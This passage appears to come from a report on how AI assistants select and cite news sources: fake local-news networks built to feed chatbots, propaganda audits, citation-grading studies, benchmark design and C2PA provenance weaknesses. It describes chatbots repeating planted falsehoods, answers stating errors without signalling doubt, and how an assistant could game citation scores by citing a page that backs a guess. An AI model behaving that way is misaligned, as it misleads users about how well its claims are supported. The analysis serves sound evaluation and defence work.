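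The network's operators also let AI crawlers in and gave them plain-text lists of articles, but it isn't clear that this helped. The National Law Review's *New Study of 10,000 Local Businesses Reveals What AI Actually Uses* reports that such lists, and structured page code, had little or no correlation with whether AI systems recommended a business. The number of pages and how recently the owner had updated them correlated strongly. The study comes from a marketing company and covers businesses, not news, but its results agree with what NewsGuard noticed about the networks that published most. A recent page on the exact subject probably matters more than how the page is coded.

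### Why foreign falsehoods may be easier

In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 Russian sites posing as local newspapers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created the sites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their responses. NewsGuard has since linked 358 sites to the same kind of operation, and Lawfare describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

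More recent results on foreign propaganda are mixed, but several of the best-known chatbots usually avoid repeating it. In the 2026 audits that NewsGuard lists, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when the questions imitated those of typical users. Leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English, but the French chatbot Le Chat repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war half the time.

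Claude's 15% measures how often it repeated false claims, while its 50% in the election audit measures how often it cited partisan sites, so the two figures don't show that it handles local politics three times as badly. An answer can cite the Alaska Navigator without containing a false statement. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If both figures cover the same answers, more than half failed without containing a factual error.

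There may still be a real difference in difficulty. No test has isolated the cause, but it may be the amount of other coverage. A false story about the war in Ukraine soon attracts fact-checks and agency reports, which a search for the story also finds, while hardly anybody writes about a candidate for a city council. When NPR asked about five council candidates in Michigan whom one of the network's sites had covered, ChatGPT cited that site every time.

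NewsGuard's results on Chinese propaganda fit this explanation. The leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin, compared with 24% in English, and NewsGuard connects the higher rate with the dominance of state-sponsored content in Mandarin. Changing the language changes which pages a chatbot can find, but it may also change how well the model reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the available pages.

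There could be other causes. AI companies have had public reports about Russian networks for years, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, will appear in any model's training data. A five-week-old site has no reputation to recognise. Also, fact-checkers need a false claim to rebut, whereas the Beacon's 16 stories could mislead by leaving out the other candidates. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by testing foreign claims that nobody has rebutted and domestic claims that many people have.

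### Ratings inside the assistant

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) extended its browser add-on to show its trust scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A subscriber who gets an answer based on TASS sees a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution". The add-on costs $4.95 a month, so the people least inclined to check a source are unlikely to have it. The score also appears after the model has written its answer, so it can warn a reader about the Beacon without removing the Beacon's influence on which candidate comes first.

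A rating has more effect if the system checks it before writing an answer. The following month, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, which answers only from the 12,000 sources it considers reliable out of the 36,000 it has rated. A list of approved sources excludes every new site until someone approves it, whether the site is an imitation or a genuine local paper.

NewsGuard has an obvious conflict of interest because it sells a chatbot. Its election audit found fault with seven competing products three months after the chatbot went on sale, and NewsGuard advertises the chatbot as free of sites posing as local news. It also licenses its data to advertisers. Critics can also argue that raters cover small outlets poorly. NewsGuard says its ratings cover sources with more than 95% of online engagement, but engagement measures popularity. Almost every site in NPR's test, and many honest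 town newspapers, would fall within the other 5%.

The reply to the first complaint is that anyone can repeat a count of citations. NPR, which doesn't sell ratings, found that ChatGPT cited a different network about half the time. NPR used different sites and questions, so this isn't a replication, but it makes the problem hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. The reply on coverage is weaker. NewsGuard's approved list includes local start-ups, one-person news sites and local government websites, so small outlets aren't excluded on principle. But analysts need time to examine an outlet, and in this case 36 domains were registered in eight minutes. Raters' best hope of keeping up is to label a whole network once they find one of its members.

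### Owners, archives and a second source

Other checks use information about the publisher or its record, and can work before a rater has assessed the site. Each would also penalise some honest publishers.

| Check | Alaska Navigator | Kalamazoo Beacon | Genuine outlet it might penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site? | One Nation, in small type at the bottom | Unknown | A resident's anonymous blog |
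| How old is the domain? | March 2026 | September 2026 | A paper that reporters founded last month |
| What has it published? | Repeated praise of one senator | 16 stories about one candidate | A newsletter about a single school |
| Does an independent local source agree? | No record of the trooper's statement | No sign of a comparison with other candidates | The only reporter in town |

Disclosing ownership would have helped with the Navigator, since the information was on the page and an assistant could have included it in the answer. A background check on the outlet could also supply it. But disclosure works only when the owner is known, and even then it may not go far enough, because One Nation doesn't have to reveal its donors. Legum found the group's six sites through the disclosures on their Facebook and Instagram ads, so a sponsor who relied on chatbots instead of advertising would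 have been harder to trace.

Publishing history is harder to fake if the record comes from somewhere else. The Navigator's own pages suggested it had existed since January, but the domain registry showed March. The range of subjects also helps identify a fake, since a real Kalamazoo newspaper would sometimes cover subjects other than McCann. A patient operator can get around this. The Austin Chronicle looked into a company that listed dozens of local-looking sites, mostly in Texas. Many weren't overtly political, but a person it interviewed pointed out that politics could come later, after the sites had built up readers and archives.

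Checking a claim against a second local source is the strongest of these defences because it tests the content itself, but often no such source exists. According to a US Senate Commerce Committee document, Texas has 5.9 local journalists per 100,000 residents and Washington state has 7.7. At the Texas rate, a town of 30,000 would have fewer than two. The second source must also be independent, which the Beacon's companion site was not.

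The source used to check the Beacon need not be a newspaper. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes they used to make but give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do. An assistant could take the list of candidates from the election office, votes from the legislature's record and promises from each campaign. If it found nothing to check the Beacon against, it could still tell the user that the site had written about only one candidate.

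### A bonus for being local

Rewarding local sources without any of these checks would make the results worse. We can illustrate this with the affordability question and the source weights from the trial by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, using invented similarity figures.

| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official voting record | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Regional newspaper's guide to all the candidates | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
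| Beacon, as an unknown source | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Beacon, as a newspaper | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Beacon, as a newspaper with a 20% local bonus | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The Beacon moves from last to first when the system classifies it as a newspaper, and the proximity bonus then puts it far ahead. Its similarity score is high because its operator wrote the pages to answer such questions. The guide to all the candidates gets no bonus because its publisher is in another city.

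In NewsGuard's audit, 87 answers cited none of the twelve sites. Favoring local sources without checking who publishes them would probably push imitation sites into some of those answers, and it would give sponsors a reason to build more such sites. The system should therefore establish who publishes a site before giving it any credit for being local. A signed publisher identity could help, though it wouldn't show that anyone working for the site had been to the place it covers.

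## Studies that grade the citations in AI answers

Counting links to sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon shows where an assistant's answers point, but not whether the linked pages back up what the answers say. To find that out, somebody has to open the links and grade them. A grader can ask four different things about a citation:

| What the grader asks | What the grader has to examine | A failure in an answer about the warehouse fire |
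|---|---|---|
| Attribution: does the link work, and does the answer name the right publisher? | The link | The answer credits the local newspaper but links to an error page |
| Support: does the page back up the statement? | The text of the page | The page doesn't say how many engines attended |
| Credibility: is the source reliable? | The publisher's record | The page is an anonymous post |
| Proximity: was the source the best placed to know? | How the publisher learned this fact | A careful national newspaper repeats the fire service's number |

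A citation to the national newspaper would pass on attribution, support and credibility but still fail on proximity.

### Citation recall and precision

The standard measures of support, citation recall and citation precision, come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), for which Nelson Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four early AI search engines. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The four engines had an average precision of 74.5%. Bing Chat, Microsoft's early assistant, had a precision of 89.5% but a recall of only 58.7%, so about four in ten of its statements lacked full support.

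Human checking is slow. The ALCE benchmark, which Tianyu Gao and colleagues published the same year, uses a language model to check whether the cited passages imply each claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits ALCE with the claim-by-claim versions of both measures and notes that small checking models now match large ones at a fraction of the cost.

Suppose an assistant makes four statements about the warehouse fire and attaches five citations:

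- The first call came at 19:34 (one citation).
- The first engine arrived nine minutes later (one citation).
- Six engines attended (two citations).
- Somebody started the fire deliberately (one citation, to a page that doesn't mention the cause).

The citations fully support three of the four statements, so recall is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Four of the five citations support their statement, so precision is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The table shows what happens to these scores when the assistant uses other sources.

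| Where the citations go | Recall | Precision | What the scores miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire service's own pages | 0.75 | 0.80 | Nothing; they catch the unsupported claim of arson |
| Sites that rewrote the fire service's statement accurately | 0.75 | 0.80 | The assistant cites copies |
| Sites that changed the number to "about ten", which the answer repeats | 0.75 | 0.80 | The number is wrong |
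| The fire service's pages, plus the anonymous post for the claim of arson | 1.00 | 1.00 | A guess now looks like a supported fact |

The last row shows a risk in training a system to score well on these measures. The assistant could get perfect scores by deleting the claim of arson, which would improve its answer, or by finding a page to cite that makes the same claim.

Support is still worth measuring, because a link to the fire service is no use if the page doesn't contain the number. But recall and precision weren't designed to compare sources, so a high score isn't evidence that an assistant chooses its sources well.

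### Eight search tools and 1,600 excerpts

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the news article an excerpt came from. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center took one excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

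The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Grok 3 linked to an error page for 154 of its 200 queries.

Some tools cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

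Of the studies that grade citations in AI answers, this one comes closest to testing proximity, because every excerpt has one known origin and some also have copies elsewhere that could be cited instead. But the known origin is that of the article, which may have taken its facts from somewhere else. If an excerpt had come from the national rewrite of the warehouse story, the right answer would have been the national site, and citing the fire service would have been counted as wrong even though the facts came from there.

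Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar ran each query only once, and they acknowledge that their test doesn't reflect how people normally use search tools. They ran it in February 2025, so the error rates describe products that are now several generations old. The distinction between an original and a syndicated copy is less likely to be outdated, because a newer model can fix a broken link and still cite a copy instead of the original.

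### Broadcasters grade the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, graded a wider range of faults. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. A team of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The table shows the percentage of answers with a significant problem.

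| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% overall, but Gemini raised that figure considerably. The average for the other three assistants was 18%. Gemini often gave no direct links, or attributed a claim to a broadcaster but linked to a different source. The sourcing grade therefore covers both faulty attribution and claims that the cited sources don't support, and sometimes complaints about which sources the assistant had used.

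The study can't show which sources the assistants would have chosen on their own, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test. The journalists may also have been biased, since they were grading how their employers' work had been used by companies that many publishers regard as rivals. The grading rules didn't penalise an answer for using other publishers, which removes the most obvious form of bias.

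The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers given to the BBC that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably understated the improvement. It also had to choose the second set of questions further ahead, which probably overstated the improvement by leaving out some of the fast-moving stories that assistants find hardest.

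The EBU does not seem to have repeated the full study in 2026. It said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun testing chatbots regularly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. One of the five criteria, transparency, includes citing high-quality sources. Several chatbots gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. A grade for the general quality of a source would not reveal this error, because a British government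 page can be reliable and still be the wrong place to look up a Scottish rule.

### When the best-placed source gets a bad grade

The broadcasters' journalists sometimes objected to sources that were well placed to know the facts. Radio-Canada asked where the 2026 World Cup would be played, and Copilot answered using only pages from FIFA, football's governing body. FIFA chose the host countries, so no source was better placed to name them. But Copilot also repeated FIFA's promotional language, calling the tournament a historic event for world football, and Radio-Canada's reviewer objected to the tone.

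In another case, the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president. Gemini cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from a Russian embassy. These sources should be reliable for the dates, but they didn't mention that Putin had stayed in office because of two constitutional changes.

Both objections are reasonable, but they concern one part of an answer. A single sourcing grade for the whole answer can't show that FIFA was a good source for the list of countries and a poor one for the tournament's importance. A company that tuned its assistant to such grades might teach it to avoid FIFA altogether, and the assistant would then get the list of countries from a source that had copied FIFA's.

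The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the EBU published alongside the study, sorts sourcing failures into 14 types. One is using interested parties as sources without disclosing their interest. Another is crediting a news agency's reports to the outlet that republished them, as Perplexity did when it attributed AFP reports to RTBF. No type covers an answer that cites a reliable outlet when a better-placed source was available.

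The journalists noticed cases where assistants relied on secondary sources. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne complained that assistants had used Wikipedia more than 40 times in place of primary sources. Radio France found a claim about Elon Musk that Gemini had taken from Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader who followed both links would not have learned who first made the claim.

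### Answers about Iceland and the European Union

A more recent study, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), graded the credibility of individual sources. It tested Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Iceland was about to hold a referendum on whether to resume talks about joining. The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate, and a system based on Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once using only a set of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once searching the web.

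Five reviewers graded 449 of the answers and flagged any source they considered unfit. The researchers call the reviewers domain experts, though all five were social science students with a background in European affairs.

| | Web search | Curated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 187 | 262 |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 65 (35%) | 16 (6%) |
| Reasons for which reviewers could flag a source | Untrustworthy, irrelevant | Outdated |
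| Reviews that judged the question answered | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Reviews that judged the sources relevant, where the question was answered | 65% | 78% |

Einarsson and colleagues say clearly that the 35% and 6% aren't comparable. The reviewers applied different standards to the two kinds of source, and they couldn't flag a curated article as untrustworthy, however much they disagreed with it. The gap is therefore not strong evidence for curated collections. The 35% is more informative by itself, but it doesn't mean that a third of the sources were bad. Reviewers flagged about 10% of the 1,088 citations in the 187 web answers.

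The curated version had a low answer rate because, when its articles didn't cover a question, it usually reported the gap instead of making up an answer. But the collection had not changed since 2013, so it lacked material on much of the 2026 debate.

Bad sources were hard to detect from the answers alone. Web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to address the question and stay within its scope, and the reviewers found no significant difference in how well they read. The reviewers judged fewer of them fit to publish with minor edits (47%, compared with 81%), but they had looked at the sources first.

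Reviewers left comments on 77 of the 110 flags against web sources. The most common objections were that the outlet was partisan (17 comments) and that the page was an opinion piece (16). Another 15 comments objected that the assistant had cited a secondary report when a primary source existed, which comes close to grading proximity, though reviewers weren't asked to do so. Their form offered only "untrustworthy" and "irrelevant" as reasons, so they probably did not flag other secondary reports. They also had no way to object that the curated articles were mostly explanations of other people's documents.

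Whether an opinion piece is a good source depends on the question. The largest group of questions, 83 of the 287, concerned the positions people took in the debate. An opponent's column is weak evidence about what membership would cost, but it may be the best source for what opponents are arguing. The totals don't show which use the reviewers had in mind when they objected to opinion pieces.

There is also little evidence of how consistently the reviewers flagged sources. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers each flagged a source in only six of those. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people who study European affairs may have their own views about membership. This matters because one of the outlets with the highest rate of flags was a broadcaster that opposes membership.

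The researchers also tested a common remedy, giving the model a list of trusted websites and asking it to prefer them. They asked all the questions again with and without the list. The list raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%.

In the main study, the web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In this experiment, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The two were run a few days apart, and the experiment required the model to return its citations in a fixed format. A grade for an assistant's sources may therefore apply only to the exact configuration the researchers tested.

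### Benchmarks for research agents

Research agents run many searches and write long reports, so they have more opportunities than an ordinary assistant to trace a claim to its origin. Benchmarks for them mostly measure whether citations support the claims they accompany. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reports citation accuracy and effective citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines citation accuracy as the percentage of citations that support their claim, and effective citations as the average number of supported citations per task. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 111 effective citations, more than any other system, while Perplexity's agent had higher citation accuracy.

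Counting effective citations rewards agents for citing copies. An agent that states the number of fire engines and links to five sites that all copied the figure can earn five effective citations, while linking only to the fire service can earn it one.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests 14 models on whether their links opened, whether the linked pages were on the right topic and whether the pages supported the facts. Factual support was the hardest test and showed the clearest differences between models. Because a link can work and lead to a relevant page that doesn't contain the claim, a quick look at a list of links gives a misleading impression of how well a report is sourced.

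Some benchmarks claim to measure source quality, but a good score in this literature mostly means that the claims are correct and the citations match them, not that the sources are credible. *DREAM* (2026), which includes a comparison of research benchmarks, defines source quality as the reliability of the evidence behind a report's claims. The measures it lists under that heading include the citation scores from DeepResearch Bench, and its own measures are factuality and "citation integrity". AuthorityBench grades the sources themselves, but by their prominence.

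*Super Research* (2026) describes a different check for over-reliance on one source, called Citation Health, which looks at whether a single reference supplies a disproportionate share of a report's citations and whether it dominates the text. This is a sensible way to spot a report that only summarises one document. But it could wrongly flag an answer about the warehouse fire that took the call time, arrival time and number of engines from the fire service's statement, and pass one that took them from three rewrites of that statement. Counting independent origins instead of references would fix this.

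Agents may particularly need such a check. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), the research behind another benchmark, DeepHalluBench, found that agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. They are more likely to encounter a claim early, and to encounter it repeatedly, if it has been copied.

The next table summarises what the main studies graded.

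| Study | Attribution | Support | Credibility | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Yes | No | No | Only for who published a text |
| EBU | Yes | Yes | As part of the sourcing grade | In some comments |
| Einarsson and colleagues | In some comments | Not for each citation | Yes | In 15 comments |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | No separate score | Yes | No | No |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Whether links open | Yes | No | No |

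None of these studies measures whether an answer cites the source best placed to know a particular fact. An assistant could do well on every measure in the table while citing only sources that carefully repeat what another source reported.

### Designing a test for the best-placed source

Such a test needs facts with a known origin. Inventing the events is easiest, because the researchers then write every page and decide who copied whom. Invented events also stop a model from answering from memory. Real events, such as road closures, would show how an assistant handles real publishers, but the researchers would have to find out who reported each fact first.

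The test also needs copies that compete with the original. For every event, the researchers could write an official page, a witness's account, an accurate rewrite, a rewrite with an error, and a story from an imitation news site that claims it had a reporter there. They should give famous publishers' names to the originals in half the events and to the copies in the other half. Otherwise, an assistant that just prefers famous publishers could pass.

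*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a test of models that grade citations. The test used a report on 25 subjects in which the researchers had planted factual errors, irrelevant links and plausible pages that don't support the claim. Adding citations to pages that accurately copy an original source would show whether a grader can recognise a citation that supports the claim but is second-hand.

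Each page has to be labeled separately for each question. The fire service's page, for instance, would get the label "decision and record" for the number of engines but "second-hand" for the road closures. The labels should also record whether the source has a stake in the answer, so that the fire service's page isn't automatically treated as the best source on whether the service responded slowly. Some questions, such as what caused the fire, should be ones that no source is well placed to answer, and an assistant should lose marks for citing anyone who claims to know.

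Pairs of questions would prevent a fixed ranking from scoring well. Suppose an assistant gets a point only if it cites both the fire service about the engines and the council about the roads. An assistant that always prefers one of them scores zero, and one that picks at random from five pages scores 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Any score well above that would mean the assistant was taking the question into account.

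The researchers should record which pages the assistant retrieved as well as which it cited. They can then calculate:

*choice score = questions for which it cited a best-placed source ÷ questions for which it retrieved one*

If an assistant retrieves a best-placed source for 60 of 100 questions and cites one for 45 of those 60, its choice score is 75%. Changing how it weights sources wouldn't help with the other 40 questions, because its searches didn't find a best-placed source for them.

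A citation doesn't prove that the assistant used the source. To check, the researchers could change the fire service's number from six to seven and leave the copies unchanged. An assistant that relies on the fire service should answer seven, or at least report the disagreement. If it still answers six and links to the fire service, it didn't base its answer on the source it cited.

At least two people should label every page independently, and the researchers should publish how often the labels matched. Labelers are likely to disagree on questions about an institution's own conduct, as the complaint about the Kremlin's pages suggests. With 200 pairs of questions, chance could move a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction, so small differences between assistants would mean little.

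The labelling would take work, but less than it might seem. Researchers could reuse proximity labels for every assistant and every new version, since the labels describe the page and the question, not the answer. The EBU's journalists had to start again with every new answer, and their feedback suggests that checking a single one could take several hours. Researchers would have to keep some of the events private, because a model trained on the labels could pass the test without being able to judge a source.

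## C2PA and what signed provenance can prove

Labelers of such a test would have to work out by hand where each page and picture came from. For pictures, signed provenance could supply part of the answer automatically. The main standard for signed provenance, C2PA, is named after the group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition, and C2PA (2026) says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have used the standard.

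To assess a photograph of the warehouse fire, an assistant needs to know when and where it was taken and whether anyone has changed it since. C2PA can record each of these facts, but it protects some of them much better than others.

### How a camera signs a photograph

Suppose the reporter at the police cordon has a camera that supports the standard. Under version 2.3 of the specification, from C2PA (2026), signing a photograph takes five steps:

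1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the file. They might include the camera's model, the time, the location and a thumbnail of the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would come out completely different if a single pixel changed. This "hard binding" ties the assertions to one exact file.
3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, in a record called the claim.
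4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the camera.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the image file.

A validator, a program that checks credentials, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the ones in the claim. It then tests the signature with the camera's public key, which matches the private key but isn't secret. The public key comes in a certificate, in which a certificate authority states whose key it is. The validator looks for that authority on a trust list. Any organisation that issues certificates can join the official list if it follows the published rules (C2PA, 2025). A manifest is "valid" if the hashes and signature match, and "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list.

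Certificates expire, so the signer can also ask a timestamp authority to sign a hash of the data together with the current time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares the authority to a notary. Years later, a validator should still be able to confirm that the signature dates from a time when the certificate was valid. A camera without an internet connection can't request a timestamp, but C2PA allows other software to add one later. A timestamp added later shows only that the picture existed by the time it was added.

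When the picture desk crops the photograph, the camera's hash no longer matches it. Editing software that supports C2PA therefore adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and a reference to the first manifest. A reader can see that the camera signed an earlier version, but has to trust the software's account of how the two versions are related.

The newspaper can also remove some of the original assertions, such as the location, but the new claim must record the removal. No one may remove the list of edits or the hashes.

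### From the cordon to the website

The credentials have to survive every program that handles the photograph after that. The table follows it from the camera to other people's websites.

| Stage | What happens to the file | What happens to the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter takes the picture | The camera creates it | The camera signs the first manifest |
| The picture desk crops it | Supporting software saves a new version | The software adds a second manifest |
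| The newspaper's website makes smaller copies | The site re-encodes the picture | They survive only if the site's software supports C2PA |
| A reader sends it in a Facebook message | Facebook re-encodes it | Facebook removes them |
| Somebody takes a screenshot | A phone creates a new file | The new file has none of the original ones |
| A national site describes the picture in words | There is no longer a picture | There is nothing left to check |

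The Facebook example comes from the blogger Sean Goedecke, who also estimates that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file, a considerable amount for a social network. By contrast, LinkedIn supports C2PA, and Pennington (2025) reported that the BBC was particularly interested in publishing there for that reason. C2PA states that its standard offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest.

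Broadcasters have a longer chain to maintain because they want credentials to last from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), describes their progress as of an October 2026 summit in Tokyo. Sony released the first camcorder that signs video in 2025. Adobe's editing program Premiere supports credentials, but the specialist video editing programs that newsrooms use do not. Archives, video servers and encoders also need to support them. Photographs are further ahead, and a growing number already have credentials when they reach broadcasters.

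Kodera recommends measuring how many credentials survive a newsroom's workflow. If files pass through six systems and each system keeps the credentials 90% of the time, only 53% of files will still have them at the end.

Kodera also uses the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster to illustrate how C2PA's purpose has changed. People once hoped it would expose fakes. As AI-generated video has become harder to recognise, the aim has shifted to signing genuine footage, so that a broadcaster can point to the signature when people dismiss a real event as AI-generated.

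### Watermarks and fingerprints

If the newspaper keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository, a watermark or fingerprint can link a picture that has lost its manifest back to that copy.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a program can read. It can contain an ID number that leads to the stored manifest. A program calculates a fingerprint from the picture's appearance, without changing the picture. A smaller or recompressed copy has nearly the same fingerprint as the original, so a search of the repository can match the two. C2PA calls both watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings.

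A fingerprint can still match a file after changes that would break a hash, even if those changes are deceptive. If somebody adds a second plume of smoke to the photograph, the altered copy may still match the original's fingerprint and so appear to have genuine credentials. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that fingerprints can't give high-confidence results and are expensive to use on a large scale, though they can help investigators who examine files by hand. They prefer to combine a signed manifest with a watermark that links back to it.

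Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the report also describes the standard's limits. According to the report, a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence credentials. That requires a secure enclave, a protected part of the camera's hardware that guards the signing process even from the camera's owner. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can show how secure the signing device is, so a validator could treat an ordinary camera's signature with more caution.

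Young and colleagues also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make genuine pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look genuine. Researchers have shown that watermarks are vulnerable to both, because attackers can remove them or copy them onto other pictures.

### Text and publishers' names

Assistants mostly retrieve text, for which C2PA support is much newer. Version 2.3 added support for plain text files, though Young and colleagues, writing in the same month, still described text support as limited to formats such as Office documents and PDFs. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 defines three methods for attaching a manifest to text. A publisher can add the manifest as invisible characters at the end of the text, put the manifest or a link to it in a comment or header block, or attach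 it to a web page's code. Encypher wrote the text specification and sells related services, so it should know the methods well but has a financial interest in making them seem useful.

The fire service could therefore sign its incident page. This would add little when an assistant fetches the page from the service's own website, since the web address already identifies the publisher. It would be more useful when another site republishes the whole statement. But copying one sentence from the middle leaves out the invisible characters, and changing "six engines" to "about ten" breaks the hash. Retrieval systems also tend to split pages into passages and discard the code, so they would need to check the signature first.

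C2PA has limited support for identifying publishers. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, its official trust list has been for certificates issued to hardware and software. That version also removed the fields that named people. A trusted manifest on the reporter's photograph may therefore show that a certain model of camera signed it, but not that the camera belonged to the newspaper.

A publisher can add its name through a separate identity assertion. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how people and organisations can use one to prove that they control a digital identity and to state their role in making a file. C2PA leaves the format to other specifications and warns that the security of the information depends on the specification the creator chose. A validator can also use its own additional trust lists. The IPTC, which sets technical standards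 for the news industry, keeps one for verified news publishers, and a search company could make one for councils and fire services.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed the claim, and that the hashed parts of the file have not changed since. A trusted certificate also identifies the product or organisation that the key belongs to.

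Signed provenance doesn't prove that the content is true. Under C2PA's principles, the specification shouldn't judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, separates authentication from verification. Authentication establishes a file's provenance, while verification checks whether the file shows what somebody says it shows. A genuine photograph with the caption about arson would pass authentication but fail verification.

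A signature also doesn't show that the signer was well placed to know something, and it doesn't remove the fire service's stake in whether its crews responded promptly.

Credentials are more useful as evidence of presence. A photograph with a reliable time and location shows that a camera was at the cordon at ten past eight, which makes it good evidence about anything visible in the picture, such as tape across Mill Lane. An assistant looking for witnesses would therefore depend heavily on the time and location assertions, and a security analysis found problems with both.

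### The security analysis

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team is at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works for the US National Security Agency. They tested validators and used formal methods, which analyse a mathematical model of a system to find ways it can fail. The full study examined version 2.2, and an April 2026 summary extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

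They judged C2PA against the two security goals that its specification claims and three more that they consider essential.

| Security goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the credentials | Yes | Validators may accept signatures made with compromised keys |
| Detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | Compromised keys defeat this as well |
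| Agree on when somebody signed the file | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp without detection |
| Get the same result from every validator | No | One validator can call a file valid and another invalid |
| Detect changes to any part of the file | No | The hash doesn't cover some parts, which may include the location |

When a company learns that a key is no longer secure, it can revoke the certificate, but the specification doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. This is for privacy, because the only method the specification permits is to ask an online service about the certificate, which could reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather let validators download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but the specification forbids it.

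The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid and another validator reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

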